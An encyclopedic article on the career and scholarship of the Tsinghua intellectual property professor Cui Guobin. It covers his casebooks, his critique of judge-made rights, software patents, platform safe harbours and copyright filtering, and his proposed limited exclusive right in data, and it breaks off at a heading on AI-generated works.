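# Cui Guobin: career and work in intellectual property law

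## Education, legal practice and career at Tsinghua

Cui Guobin (崔国斌) is a professor of intellectual property law at Tsinghua University in Beijing and, since 2025, dean of its law school. Intellectual property law gives people exclusive rights in things they have written, designed or invented, and Cui has published on most of its branches since 1997. Cui's name comes up in discussions of AI and copyright because disputes in that field depend on older rules about authorship and copying. They include who owns a picture that a model made from a user's instructions, and whether a developer may copy millions of works to build the model. Cui had worked on those rules for more than twenty years before turning to AI, in casebooks on copyright and patent law and in articles on online platforms and data. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, described a growing number of these disputes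 in China and growing calls for a comprehensive law, which the State Council, China's cabinet, was still drafting.

Cui Guobin is easy to confuse with Cui Jianyuan (崔建远), a civil law scholar who also taught at Tsinghua. Cui Jianyuan took his law degrees at Jilin University in 1981 and 1984 and works mainly on property and contract, according to Southeast University Law School's *Jianyuan Cui(崔建远)* (2026). The two became slightly easier to confuse in June 2026, when Cui Jianyuan moved full time to Jinan University and became honorary dean of its school of law and intellectual property, as 孙 (2026) reported in *著名法学家崔建远受聘为暨南大学文科荣誉资深教授*. From here on, "Cui" alone means Cui Guobin.

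### From chemistry to patent law

The fullest biography, Tsinghua University Law School's *CUI Guobin* (2021), lists a B.Sc. in chemistry, an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) and a Ph.D. in law, all from Peking University, and then a second LL.M. from Yale Law School. Neither it nor the biographies published by other universities give dates for these degrees. Cui probably did much of the legal training in the late 1990s, since the first listed article, on punitive damages in China, came out in 1997 and the Tsinghua post began in 2002. The Yale degree could have come before or after the move to Tsinghua.

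Cui practised law in Beijing and Shanghai for some years between studying and becoming a professor. *Prof. Guobin CUI*, a biography from CUHK Law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives the field as intellectual property litigation and licensing, meaning infringement lawsuits and contracts that let others use a protected work or invention. No biography names a law firm or gives the length of this period.

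Several of Cui's early publications fit the scientific background. In 1999 Cui wrote on whether gene sequences can be patented, a question that requires some knowledge of what a sequence is and how a laboratory isolates one. An article on gene patents and the sharing of their benefits followed in 2000. A 2005 article discussed whether patent law should require companies that use genetic material to disclose this and obtain consent beforehand. The other early publications covered more common legal subjects: company mergers under antitrust law, arbitration of patent disputes in the United States, and the doctrine of equivalents, under which a product can infringe a patent even if it differs slightly from the patent's wording.

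### Tsinghua and the visiting posts

When Cui arrived in 2002, Tsinghua's modern law school was three years old. The university had lost its original law school when the government reorganised the universities in the early 1950s, and it re-established one in April 1999, according to Tsinghua University Law School's *Dean's Message*. The message, which Cui now signs, praises a faculty that mostly combines experience abroad with experience in legal practice. It is a standard welcome text and poor evidence of Cui's own opinions, but the description matches his career.

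Cui's experience abroad is mostly American. In 2008 he worked as an intern for Judge Randall Rader at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in Washington, and was a visiting scholar at George Washington University in the same city. The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from across the United States, so its judgments largely settle what American patent law means in practice. Rader later became its chief judge and in 2011 wrote the court's leading opinion on patent applicants who hide relevant earlier technology from the patent office. In 2017 Cui published an article on applicants' duty to disclose such technology, from the Chinese side. There is no record of a link between the article and the internship, though a visitor to the court would very likely have come across the subject.

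Cui later made shorter visits to the University of Chicago in July 2012, the University of Washington in May 2013 and the University of New South Wales in February 2018. In August 2020 and again in 2021, Cui held a visiting post at the National University of Singapore and taught a course on Chinese intellectual property law. Cui has also stayed connected to Yale, joining a panel in January 2025 at a forum on Yale and Chinese legal education. According to Peking University Law School's *Peking University-Yale High-end Forum on Legal Education*, the speakers compared Chinese and American legal education and discussed how young scholars develop.

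At Tsinghua, Cui teaches general and advanced courses on intellectual property, more specialised ones on patents and licensing, and a course on Chinese civil law. The last covers the general law of property, contract and liability, of which intellectual property is a specialised branch. Cui also lists antitrust and law and economics as research interests. Law and economics studies how legal rules affect people's incentives, so it applies naturally to patents and copyrights, which are usually justified as rewards for creating things.

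Cui appears to have become a full professor between August 2020 and August 2021, though this is inferred from a job title. Tsinghua's biography describes the Singapore post as "visiting associate professor/visiting professor" for August 2020 and 2021, which suggests that Cui's rank at Tsinghua changed between the two visits. The Hong Kong biography, which is undated but mentions the August 2020 visit, still lists Cui as "Associate Professor". Tsinghua's biography is dated 25 August 2021, but this does not help date the promotion because the text calls Cui dean and so must have been revised years later.

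Cui has held three offices at the school, including associate dean for international affairs and academics from July 2016 to June 2019, according to Tsinghua University Law School (the Hong Kong biography gives July 2019). An undated profile at Queen Mary University of London still lists this office as current, but it is several years out of date. Cui remains director of the Center for Intellectual Property and is now also dean. The previous dean, the criminal law scholar Zhou Guangquan, served from July 2022 to June 2025, according to Tsinghua University Law School's *ZHOU Guangquan* (2020). The school's *Current Administrators* now lists Cui first, without a date of appointment, so the handover came in mid-2025 or soon after.

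### Work for the courts

Alongside teaching, Cui has held several positions at Chinese courts. From 2016 to 2020, Cui was a "specialist juror" at the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, which opened in 2014 and hears patent cases and appeals against decisions of the national patent office, among other things.

The word "juror" most likely translates the Chinese term for a people's assessor, a citizen who joins professional judges on the panel that hears a case. It may mislead readers who know the Anglo-American jury, where twelve lay people decide the facts apart from the judge. On an ordinary panel of three, the assessor votes with the judges on both the facts and the law, and the votes count equally. On the panels of seven that Chinese courts use for some major cases, assessors vote only on the facts. Courts that hear technical cases recruit some assessors for their expertise, which explains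 the word "specialist". If this reading is right, Cui took part in deciding cases. An assessor's term is five years, which would fit the dates.

Cui is a legal adviser to two courts. One is the Beijing High People's Court, the highest in the city, which issues its own guidelines on how judges should try copyright cases. The other is the court of Haidian District, where Tsinghua and many of Beijing's technology companies are located. Chinese courts keep lists of academics whom they can consult on difficult points of law or on draft guidelines, but these advisers have no vote and judges are free to ignore their advice. Cui is also an adjunct researcher at the Supreme People's Court's Center for Judicial Protection of Intellectual Property. These titles show that Cui, who writes about judges, has worked close to them, but they are not evidence of influence on any particular judgment.

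### What copyright and patents protect

Copyright protects works such as novels, songs, paintings, films, photographs and computer programs. It arises as soon as the work exists, without registration, and in China it normally lasts for the author's life plus fifty years. During that time, others need permission to copy the work, adapt it or put it online. A patent protects a technical invention, such as a drug or a battery design, and the inventor has to apply for it. The patent office grants one only if the invention is new, would not have been obvious to a skilled person, and works in practice. In exchange for publishing how the invention works, the inventor gets up to twenty years of exclusive use.

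Copyright and patents also differ in what counts as infringement. Someone who independently writes the same melody as another composer doesn't infringe copyright, because they haven't copied it, but someone who independently arrives at a patented invention can still infringe the patent. Patents are therefore the stronger right while they last, and the law makes them harder to get.

The main hurdle for copyright is originality, which requires that a work come from its author and show some creative choice. Law.asia's *Recognising copyright of AI-generated works* divides the Chinese test into independence, which excludes plagiarism, and creativity, which excludes mere labour or mechanical routine. An alphabetical telephone directory fails the creativity requirement however much work went into it. Chinese courts already apply this test to machine output. In a case over an AI-generated article,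 described in Mondaq's *AI Generated Content*, the court first considered whether the article was an independent creation and whether its outward form differed from existing works. It awarded 1,500 yuan for losses and costs. Krzysztofek (2025), in *AI-Assisted Works*, finds that the United States, China and the European Union all in principle reserve copyright for creations that involve meaningful human creative choices. They differ on how much choice is enough.

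Copyright in an original work protects the particular form an author gives to an idea (the expression), but not the idea itself. A writer may use the theme of two lovers from feuding families, but may not copy the dialogue of a recent novel about them. A detailed plot falls between the theme and the exact words, so judges have to decide case by case whether someone who borrows from it has taken ideas or expression. Prompts, the instructions that a user types into an AI model, raise the same difficulty, because they consist of words but much of a prompt may only describe what the user would like to see. Sookman (2026), in *Copyright in AI Prompts*, discusses a Chinese judgment of November 2025 in which the court had to consider whether the prompts for an image generator could be original works or were only unprotectable ideas.

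Fair use (合理使用) is use of a protected work that the law allows without permission or payment. American law has an open test in which a judge weighs four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work, and can apply them to a technology that Congress never thought of. Article 24 of China's Copyright Law instead lists twelve kinds of use, such as private study, quotation in a review and copying a few pages for a class, plus a final item for uses that other laws or regulations permit. A use on the list must also not interfere with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner. Training an AI model is not among the twelve, so a developer who wants to rely on fair use in China has to fit the training under an existing item or persuade a court to look beyond the list.

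### Court decisions in a system of statutes

How readily a Chinese court can do that depends on what judges may do with a statute. China belongs to the civil law tradition. Its judges must base their judgments on a provision of written law and, unlike English and American judges, are not formally bound by the earlier rulings of higher courts.

In practice, the Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations, which are general rules on how to apply a statute. They read much like legislation, and lower courts must follow them. Since 2010 the court has also selected "guiding cases", which judges in similar disputes are supposed to take into account. Judges may cite these cases in their reasoning, but not as the legal basis of the decision. A well-known judgment from a Beijing or Shanghai court can also influence later ones simply because other judges find it persuasive. For example, courts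 routinely apply the distinction between idea and expression, although China's Copyright Law does not state it as a general rule.

In September 2026 China's top court published its first document devoted to trying AI disputes, which has 24 articles. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026), it covers deepfakes, copyright, data training and accidents with self-driving cars. The document is titled "Opinions", a form the court normally uses to guide judges rather than to issue binding interpretations, but lower courts are unlikely to ignore it in practice.

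Judges in China therefore have more discretion than the textbook account of a statute-based system suggests, and a student who reads only the statutes will miss much of the law. This is one reason to teach it through cases, as Cui does. That discretion also raises the question of how far a judge may go when no statute covers the thing in dispute, which Cui addressed in a 2006 article criticising judge-made intellectual property law.

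## The casebooks and the critique of judge-made rights

Peking University Press published Cui's copyright casebook, 著作权法：原理与案例, in 2014. The Chinese title means "Copyright Law: Principles and Cases", though Tsinghua University Law School translates it as "Copyright Law: Cases and Materials", the usual title for an American casebook. American law schools have taught from casebooks since the 1870s because students can learn the rules of the common law by reading enough decisions. A casebook for Chinese students also needs to cover the principles, so it explains what the statute provides, then presents edited judgments in which courts apply it, followed by questions that ask the student to test the reasoning or change the facts.

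Tsinghua lists no later edition of the copyright book, but its list of publications stops in 2021. The 2014 text predates the 2020 amendment of the Copyright Law. The statute's list of protected works used to end with other works provided for by laws or regulations, but now ends with any other intellectual achievement that has the features of a work, so courts can recognise new kinds of work.

The companion volume on patent law came earlier and has two editions. Tsinghua's page dates them to 2012 and 2015 in Cui's biography, but to 2011 and 2016 in the list of publications. Either way, the second edition followed within about five years, so the book was probably used regularly in teaching. The school calls both casebooks "popular", but Cui is its dean, so the praise is not independent. Chinese writers on AI-generated content still cite the copyright volume when they discuss originality.

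### Originality, case by case

China's *Copyright Law Implementing Regulations* (State Council, 2013) define a work as an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that can be reproduced in tangible form. They define creation as intellectual activity that directly produces a work, and exclude people who only organise the work, give advice or supply materials. This helps a judge decide who the author is, but neither definition establishes how much choice makes something original.

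Chinese typefaces are a hard case for copyright because a font designer draws thousands of characters and each must stay recognisable, which leaves limited room for choice. The software company Founder sued Procter & Gamble for printing two characters from one of its fonts on shampoo bottles. In 2010 the Haidian court in Beijing held that the font as a whole could be a work of art, but that the single characters could not. Founder lost again on appeal in 2011 because the court held that whoever buys font software for design work has implied permission to use the characters commercially. The appeal court left the question of originality open, so a student who knew only the results would wrongly think that the two courts agreed on it. Cui published an article on copyright in typefaces and fonts, also in 2011.

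Courts disagreed for longer about whether live sports broadcasts were original enough to be works. A director chooses among many cameras and decides when to show a replay or a close-up, but nobody scripts the match, and viewers expect fairly conventional coverage. The Chinese web company Sina sued the operator of a rival site for streaming football matches. A Beijing district court held in 2015 that the broadcasts were works. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found too little originality in 2018, and the Beijing High People's Court reversed that decision in 2020. Between the last two judgments, Cui published an article on the "selection" of an originality standard for such video. The word suggests that Cui sees the threshold as a choice made by the legal system rather than a fact about the footage.

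Folk songs raise a different problem, because they often have no identifiable author. The Copyright Law leaves folklore to separate rules from the State Council, which had issued none by 2003. That year the Beijing High People's Court let a township of the Hezhe, a small ethnic group in the north-east, sue over a popular song based on their folk music. Two years later Cui published *Abandoning the Notion of Collective Authorship*, subtitled "The End of the Problem of Folklore Copyright". To judge by that title, Cui wanted to give up the idea that a community can be an author, which would remove the usual basis for copyright in folklore.

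### Protection outside the statutes

In China, a claimant whose material is not original, and so not protected by copyright, can sometimes still win on other grounds. A newspaper in the southern region of Guangxi that had paid for the right to print weekly television listings sued a coal miners' newspaper for reprinting them. In 1994 the appeal court held that the listings lacked the originality that copyright requires, but it ruled for the claimant because preparing them had taken skilled labour and the general principles of civil law protected the result.

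In *知识产权法与反不正当竞争法一般条款的关系* (2019), an article on intellectual property law and the general clause of unfair competition law, Cui's Tsinghua colleague Jiang Ge cites this judgment as an early example of a wider practice. The general clause requires businesses to compete fairly and in good faith. Courts mostly relied on the civil law principle of good faith in the early cases and later turned to the general clause. Jiang lists recent disputes over sports programmes, game rules, live streams of games, links to other sites' content, and fan fiction, in which some courts declined to apply intellectual property statutes.

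Cui criticized rights of this kind in *A Critique on Judge-made Law of Intellectual Property*, published in *China Legal Science* in 2006. Li Yang (2006) also opposed them in *知的財産権の観念について*, the Japanese version of an article on the principle that only statutes can create intellectual property rights. Li argues the case against judge-made rights in some detail, though Cui's reasons may differ.

Li begins with the idea that people own what they have worked to produce. This intuition was behind the television judgment, and Li objects that it could expand protection without limit, because almost everything anyone might want to copy took some labour. It is also hard to say what a right in an intellectual product contains. A judge can go and look at the edges of a field, but someone has to decide whether a right in a television schedule covers the times, the order of the programmes or only the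 printed page.

A new right for one newspaper takes away a freedom from other newspapers and their readers, so for Li a statute has to limit rights as well as create them. Those limits would achieve little if judges could grant protection that the statute withholds, so Li concludes that the principle binds courts as well as legislators. Li limits the role of civil law and unfair competition law to regulating particular conduct and protecting certain interests or advantages. On this view, a court could stop a newspaper from passing off its listings as a rival's, but could not give the rival something close to copyright in them.

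### Are the gaps deliberate?

The obvious reply is that legislators are slow and judges have to decide the case in front of them. In *知识产权的观念*, an article on the concept of intellectual property, Yi Jiming (2005) had defended a larger role for civil law. Yi starts from a lawsuit by three engineers against the instrument maker Sokkia. In January 2000 the engineers had used a new testing method to find a design error in one of the company's surveying instruments. The error could shift a horizontal angle by up to 20 seconds of arc, although the instrument was rated for an error of at most two seconds. The finding was probably valuable, but the discovery of a flaw in somebody else's product isn't obviously a work or an invention.

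Yi regards intellectual property as a continuation of traditional property and thinks that its existing categories fit new cases poorly, so courts should use traditional civil law to carry out the aims of the intellectual property statutes. Li denies that there is any shortage of categories. *Law-making functions of the Chinese courts* (2006) defends judges more generally. It points out that judges in both civil law and common law countries have to apply general rules to particular facts, and that the tension between certainty and discretion is universal.

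The reply has some force in China, where nearly twenty years passed between the major copyright amendments of 2001 and 2020. But it assumes that a missing right is an oversight. *数据产品确权的体系批判* (2024), an article against new property rights in data products, argues that the gaps in intellectual property protection for these products are deliberate and leave space for the public domain. The television listings fit that description fairly well, since copyright law has a test for such material and the listings failed it. The lack of a statutory right is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice when the technology is new, because legislators who had never seen a live stream of a video game cannot have decided to leave it unprotected.

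Jiang's objection to the general clause doesn't depend on what legislators intended. The copyright and patent statutes reflect a great deal of experience with particular kinds of innovation, so a judge who applies one of them doesn't have to work out each answer afresh. Copyright law, for instance, has rules on who owns a work, how long protection lasts and which uses are free. A judge who relies on the general clause lacks most of this guidance. Jiang would keep the clause as a last resort and have courts make fuller use of the specific statutes, while staying cautious about any expansion of rights in information. This seems more workable than a complete ban, though judges would still have to decide when they have reached the last resort.

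### Drawing the boundaries of a right

Cui returned to the limits of intellectual property in *A Theory of Entitlement Delineation for Intellectual Property*, published in the *Peking University Law Journal* in 2014. "Entitlement" is a term from law and economics that the American scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed made standard in 1972, when they separated who has an entitlement from how the law protects it. The law may let the owner forbid a use, or may require the owner to tolerate it in return for a payment set by a court. Delineating a right in this sense means fixing what it covers and what its owner can do about a use, which is a more detailed task than deciding whether the right should exist.

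Cui's later work on standard-essential patents is a practical example of the task. A manufacturer must use these patents to make a product that follows a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones. Their owners usually promise the standards body to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In *标准必要专利权人选择许可环节的自由* (2024), Cui asks whether this promise obliges owners to license any company that requests it, from chip makers to makers of finished phones or cars.

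Cui argues that courts should interpret the promise case by case, considering the wording of the standards body's policy, the needs of the companies using the standard, the owner's administrative costs and the customs of the industry. If the policy doesn't specify a level of the supply chain, the owner may choose whom to license. But an owner who takes action against a component maker must then offer that company a licence. Cui sees no need for direct antitrust intervention, because licensing only the makers of finished products usually does little harm to competition.

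Cui therefore gives judges a substantial role in deciding how far an existing commitment reaches, but does not let them create a new kind of property. Where the statute is at fault, Cui turns to the legislature. *專利申請人現有技術披露義務研究* (2017), Cui's article on the duty of patent applicants to disclose relevant earlier technology, accepts that the duty could in theory help examiners who know less than applicants. But Cui concludes from American experience that a stricter duty makes honest applicants take excessive precautions, fails to deter dishonest ones and wastes money in litigation. Examiners with digital search tools also gain little from what applicants disclose. Cui recommends that China amend its Patent Law to drop the duty, and does not ask courts to stop enforcing it.

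The same division of labour explains how a critic of judge-made rights could write two books built on court decisions. Courts have to decide whether a particular typeface or football broadcast is original, because the statute cannot do so in advance. In the television case, the court was engaged in ordinary interpretation when it found that the listings were not original, but it made new law when it protected them anyway. A casebook can also include a judgment without endorsing it, since a wrongly decided case can be very good for teaching.

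The distinction is harder to maintain in some areas. China's Patent Law does not mention the doctrine of equivalents, which the Supreme People's Court adopted in a judicial interpretation in 2001. The doctrine extends existing rights but creates no new type of right. Cui has also written about rights that the courts did much to develop. A 2021 article covers infringement of the "merchandising right" in personal names, or control over the commercial use of a well-known name. Chinese statutes protect names but do not list a separate merchandising right.

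## Articles on software, online platforms and data

In 2005, a year before his critique of judge-made rights, Cui published three articles on whether patents can cover software. Copyright already protected computer programs in China, but mainly against copying of the code. A competitor who studies what a program does and writes new code to do the same job copies the idea but not its expression, so a developer needs a patent to prevent this. But China's Patent Law excludes "rules and methods for mental activities", and an algorithm (a series of steps for solving a problem) can closely resemble such a method.

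### Patents on software

One of the articles is titled *The Boundary between Tangible Technology and Abstract Idea*. The usual illustration of that boundary is the American case *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981). Rubber has to stay in a heated mould for the right length of time, which can be calculated from the temperature with a well-known formula. The applicants' process measured the temperature constantly, had a computer repeat the calculation, and opened the mould at the right time. The Supreme Court held that the process as a whole was eligible for a patent, although the formula itself could not be patented. In 1972 the same court had refused a patent on a method for converting one kind of binary number into another, because the patent would in practice have covered the mathematics wherever a computer used it.

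Tsinghua University Law School translates the titles of the other two articles as *Protecting "Literal Work" under Patent Law*, which is about the text of programs, and *The Patentability of "Computer + Program"*. The second title points to a drafting problem. An applicant who can't patent a formula may claim a computer programmed to apply it. The computer is tangible, but if that were enough for a patent, the exclusion of formulas would depend on how a lawyer worded the application.

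Chinese examiners now ask whether a method uses technical means to solve a technical problem. Their guidelines have included AI examples since 2020. A general method for building a mathematical model fails the test, while a method of training a neural network to process images can pass. It would be inaccurate to call the second method "tangible", because it changes nothing physical outside the computer. The boundary Cui wrote about in 2005 is still the one that matters for AI patents, but a physical result no longer reliably identifies it.

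### Notice and takedown

Cui's other early interest in technology was indirect infringement, the liability of a service, such as a video site, for its users' infringements. In 2006 he commented on a case against Kuro, a Taiwanese file-sharing service. In a more ambitious 2013 article, *A Farewell to Safe Harbor*, which Tsinghua lists as *Remodeling ISPs' Indirect Infringement Rule*, Cui argues that China should abandon the safe harbor rule, which most countries use to deal with pirated uploads.

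The rule comes from a 1998 American statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. When a user uploads a film without permission, the copyright owner has to find the copy and send the site a notice identifying it. If the site removes the copy promptly, it owes no damages, a protection called a safe harbour. A site loses this protection if it ignores an infringement that it knows about or that is obvious (a "red flag"), but it has no general duty to search for infringements. Yao Zhiwei writes in *公法阴影下的避风港*, an article on the safe harbour and public law, that the European Union, Japan and Taiwan adopted versions of the rule, as did China in its Tort Liability Law. In China today, a platform that does nothing after an adequate notice shares liability with the user for the additional damage, according to Asia IP's *Rules for determining civil liability of online platforms for IP infringement*.

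Cui objects that the safe harbour requires too little of platforms and removes their incentive to prevent infringement. The media company Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube illustrates his objection. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. In 2012, an American appeals court held that such general estimates were not enough to remove the safe harbour, which depended on knowledge of particular infringing clips. A site that knew it had a large piracy problem could therefore keep its protection while waiting for notices.

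In Cui's account, courts in both countries responded by limiting the red-flag test or using other doctrines instead. These included inducement, which applies to a service that encourages its users to infringe, and vicarious liability, which in American law applies to a service that profits from infringements it could control. Cui accepts that these measures reduced piracy but thinks they distorted the law. China was then preparing to amend its Copyright Law, and Cui wanted the legislature to drop the safe harbour and return to the general law of liability for harm.

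Under Cui's rule, a platform with general knowledge of infringement by its users would have to take reasonable measures to reduce the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A platform that failed to do so would be liable even for a clip it did not know about. The phrase is also used in British workplace safety law, where employers must take precautions until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk. If read the same way, Cui's rule would probably require automatic detection from a large video site, but much less from a small poetry forum.

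### Who pays for a filter

In 2017 Cui wrote an article in *China Legal Science* about a filtering duty, a legal duty on platforms to use technology to detect and block infringing uploads. A typical filter stores a digital fingerprint of each protected film or song and compares new uploads with it. These systems are expensive; Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, YouTube's version.

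The 2013 rule would make platforms bear the cost of prevention, up to a reasonable limit. Copyright owners would still have to supply material for comparison, because a filter can't recognise a film without it. In an article on the EU's 2019 copyright directive and its lessons for China, Mo Lin proposes that owners also pay part of the cost, and that a platform's duty depend on its ability to identify and control infringing material. That division seems fairer to smaller platforms, though it favours large studios over individual musicians, who may not be able to afford their share.

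Yao points out that Chinese public law already requires platforms to screen what users post, while private law exempts them from screening on behalf of copyright owners. Yao wants to keep the two duties separate, because courts may treat a failure to find banned content as evidence of fault in a private lawsuit. The existing screening probably lowers the cost of a copyright filter, but recognising a thirty-second film clip is a different task from finding a banned phrase.

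Zhu Kaixin (2019) also called for an end to the safe harbour in *Reconstruction of the Rules on the Internet Service Providers' Copyright Indirect Infringement*, but the legislature kept it in the Civil Code of 2020. Chen Jinchuan (2024) writes in *对网络服务提供者版权过滤义务的审视*, a study of the filtering duty under current law, that a Supreme People's Court interpretation explicitly excludes any duty of active monitoring. Chen argues that courts would upset the balance of notice and takedown if they treated filtering as one of the "necessary measures" that a platform must take after a notice.

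Some courts have come close to doing that. In 2022 a court in Xi'an ordered the video app Douyin to delete, filter and block clips of a Tencent drama series and to pay more than 32 million yuan. The order covered only one series, so it was much narrower than a duty to check every upload against every registered work, but it still required Douyin to look for copies that no notice had identified.

### The speech objection

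In *The Freedom of Speech Scrutiny of Copyright Filtering Measures* (2021), Cui responded to the objection that a filter works before anyone sees the upload, so a mistake can silence a lawful critic without a hearing. Cui begins by noting that infringing copies are not protected speech. Because copyright law also leaves ideas free and permits fair use, Cui thinks it already takes account of speech and lawmakers designing a filter do not need to add a separate free-speech defence.

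Cui then applies a test from American constitutional law. A filter that looks for copied material regardless of the opinion it expresses is "content-neutral" and faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute on such grounds, so in China the test serves as advice to lawmakers. Cui believes a filter would pass if it catches only uploads containing a substantial part of a work, uses a reasonable standard for matches, and has people available to correct errors. With those safeguards, Cui considers it reasonable to impose a duty to filter on some platforms.

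The threshold helps a reviewer who quotes two lines of a song, but not one who needs a long extract to criticise it. Jiao Heping (2023), in *算法私人执法对版权公共领域的侵蚀及其应对*, finds that automated copyright enforcement leaves less room for personal use, quotation and research, partly because infringement is too complicated for an algorithm to judge. Liu Jianhua and Zhang Junfa (2024), in *China's Choice of Copyright "Algorithm Filtering"*, share this concern and reject a general duty to filter. They would still encourage capable platforms to filter works that attract heavy traffic, and would let courts consider filtering when deciding whether a platform was at fault. In practice this may be fairly close to a duty on "some" platforms. *Construction of Cooperation Mechanism of Copyright Filtering Under the Open Innovation Paradigm* (2025) would leave filtering entirely voluntary.

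Much of the disagreement depends on how often platforms block lawful material. Cui considers deliberate over-filtering very unlikely, and a video site does lose viewers when it removes popular clips. But a site that may have to pay damages for every missed film also has a reason to be cautious. YouTube's figures for the first half of 2021 give some support to each side. Content ID made more than 722 million claims. Users disputed fewer than 1 per cent of them, but about 60 per cent of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour, which amounts to roughly 2.2 million wrong claims in six months. The low dispute rate is weak evidence that the filter was accurate, because an unknown number of other users may have had a good case and not disputed the claim.

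In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld the filtering provision in the 2019 directive, but said that a filter unable to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. Cui's manual corrections might not meet that standard, because they come after the filter has blocked a lawful upload.

### A limited exclusive right in data

In 2002, Cui co-wrote an article on the legal protection of databases. In *Towards a Theory of Limited Exclusive Right to Big Data* (2019), Cui argues that existing intellectual property law meets most of the data industry's needs but leaves one gap. Copyright can protect a collection if its selection or arrangement is original, and trade secret law can protect one that its owner keeps confidential. A large collection that is unoriginal and open to the public has no specific protection. Cui expects a market failure because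 firms will invest too little in such collections if competitors can copy them freely.

Cui's remedy is a limited exclusive right in data. It would protect collections that are substantial in size and required substantial investment. The owner could control only the communication of the collection to the public. Cui says this preserves the freedom of later users, which suggests that a competitor could still download the collection and analyse it privately. The EU has had a broader database right since 1996. It lasts fifteen years and also covers extraction, meaning the transfer of a substantial part of the contents to another medium, even if nobody publishes the copy.

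A recent Chinese case resembles the situation Cui had in mind. DataTang, a Beijing company, owned 1,505 hours of recorded speech and had made about 200 hours of it public under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Yinmu, a Shanghai company, copied those 200 hours and displayed them on its website to attract users. Huang, Fan and Song (2026) describe the rulings in *Data as Intellectual Property*. The Beijing Internet Court treated the recordings as a trade secret. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court disagreed because DataTang had published them, but it found a violation of the general clause of unfair competition law and upheld damages of 100,000 yuan.

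Wu (2024), in *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies*, reads the DataTang judgment as a framework for later cases. Under this framework, copyright law should first protect a public dataset with an original selection or arrangement as a compilation. The DataTang recordings were protected under the general clause because the more specific forms of protection did not apply to them.

Under Cui's proposal, the court would first ask whether DataTang had invested substantially and whether the collection was large enough. DataTang very likely meets the investment test. Whether it meets the size test is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether to count the 200 public hours or all 1,505. If the collection qualified, Yinmu would infringe by putting it online, and DataTang would not need to prove that the two companies competed or that Yinmu had behaved dishonestly. Yinmu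 could still record its own speakers reading the same sentences. If it had downloaded the 200 hours only to improve its speech recognition software, it would have broken the terms of the licence but not infringed the right Cui proposes.

### Are the existing remedies enough?

DataTang won without the new right, so a critic can fairly ask what the right would add. A licence binds only those who accept it, so contract law would not always help. If Yinmu passed the recordings to a third company, DataTang would probably have no contract claim against that company. Yan Binbin (2026) argues more generally in *The establishment and construction of a new type of data property rights* that data transactions lack stability without clearly defined rights, and that competition law offers only passive protection.

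Trade secret law is poorly suited to public data. Some owners argue that a database remains secret as a whole even if anyone can look up single entries. Chen (2026), in *Against Trade Secrets Protection for "Semi-Public" Databases*, rejects this argument where access is open to an indefinite public, and finds no convincing argument that firms need the protection as an incentive. Lü Bingbin (2024), in *数据知识产权登记*, an article on data registration, argues that trade secret protection discourages access and reuse. Lü proposes protecting more kinds of data than the EU does but giving owners fewer powers over it, a design that resembles Cui's.

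The general clause is flexible, but its application is hard to predict. Wei Yuanshan (2023) proposed a specific rule on commercial data in *我国反不正当竞争法商业数据专条的制度构建* and found 32 recent disputes over such data. The courts held the copying lawful in only four and dismissed one for lack of evidence. The uncertainty is therefore a greater problem for firms that want to reuse data than for those that own it. In 2025 the legislature added a rule against obtaining data by improper means such as fraud or breaking through technical protection. A company that downloads an open database may have done neither, so the rule leaves much of the gap Cui identified.

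Zhu Jianjun, of Shenzhen's intellectual property tribunal, argues in *数据财产权益应采用反不正当竞争法保护模式* (2024) that unfair competition law is sufficient to protect data and that a property right would be too exclusive. Chinese policy has taken a middle course. In its 2022 data policy, the government separated the rights to hold data, process it and market data products, and avoided the word "ownership". Huang and colleagues report that pilot regions had issued over 48,000 certificates for processed datasets by the end of 2025. Courts treat a certificate as initial evidence that a company obtained its data lawfully, but not as an exclusive right.

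Figures in the same article raise doubts about the market failure argument. China had more than 110,000 high-quality datasets in 2025, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, although it had no right of the kind Cui proposed. Many of these datasets may be private, so the growth does not prove that companies invest enough in public ones. But the argument also gets little support from Europe, where a 2005 European Commission review found that the EU's database right had no proven effect on the production of databases.

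### Data rights and reuse

The main objection to data rights is that they obstruct reuse. Data is often most useful when combined, and a company that needs thousands of collections may have to negotiate with thousands of owners, any of whom can refuse. *数据产品确权的体系批判*, the 2024 article that regards the gaps in the law as deliberate, also objects to overlapping protection. Someone whose collection fails copyright's originality test could claim a data right instead and escape the limits that copyright places on owners.

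In *数据确权* (2023), Xiong Bingwan and He Juan defend property rights in data against an older concern that companies would gain at the expense of the people the data describes. They reply that personal information law protects those people separately and that any property right would be subject to it. This does not answer the economic objection, which matters more for Cui's proposal.

Li Mingxuan's *On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the economic objection to AI. Developers build large language models mostly from public web pages and open-source datasets. Li argues that stronger data rights put this practice at legal risk and that licensing cannot solve the problem, because there are too many owners and their data is hard to trace once a developer has used it. Li would allow developers to use public data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building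 a model, unless the owner has opted out by technical means.

Cui had already answered such concerns in the 2019 proposal by limiting the right to communication to the public. A developer who copies a public database onto its own servers and trains a model there communicates nothing to the public at that stage, so most of Li's objection applies to rights broader than Cui's. Liu Wenjie proposes such a broader right in *数据产权的法律表达* (2023), an article on the legal form of data rights. Liu's right centres on control over access and also covers copying and use, so it would apply directly to the developer's copying and training.

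Open-source datasets are a harder case for Cui. Their makers often collect material from other sites and publish it for anyone to download. If that material includes a substantial part of a qualifying collection, the makers would need its owner's permission, even though developers who train on the dataset would not. The right Cui proposes could therefore reduce the supply of training data even if training itself remains lawful. This would mostly hurt universities and small companies that can't collect the data themselves.

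## Writing on AI-generated works and training data

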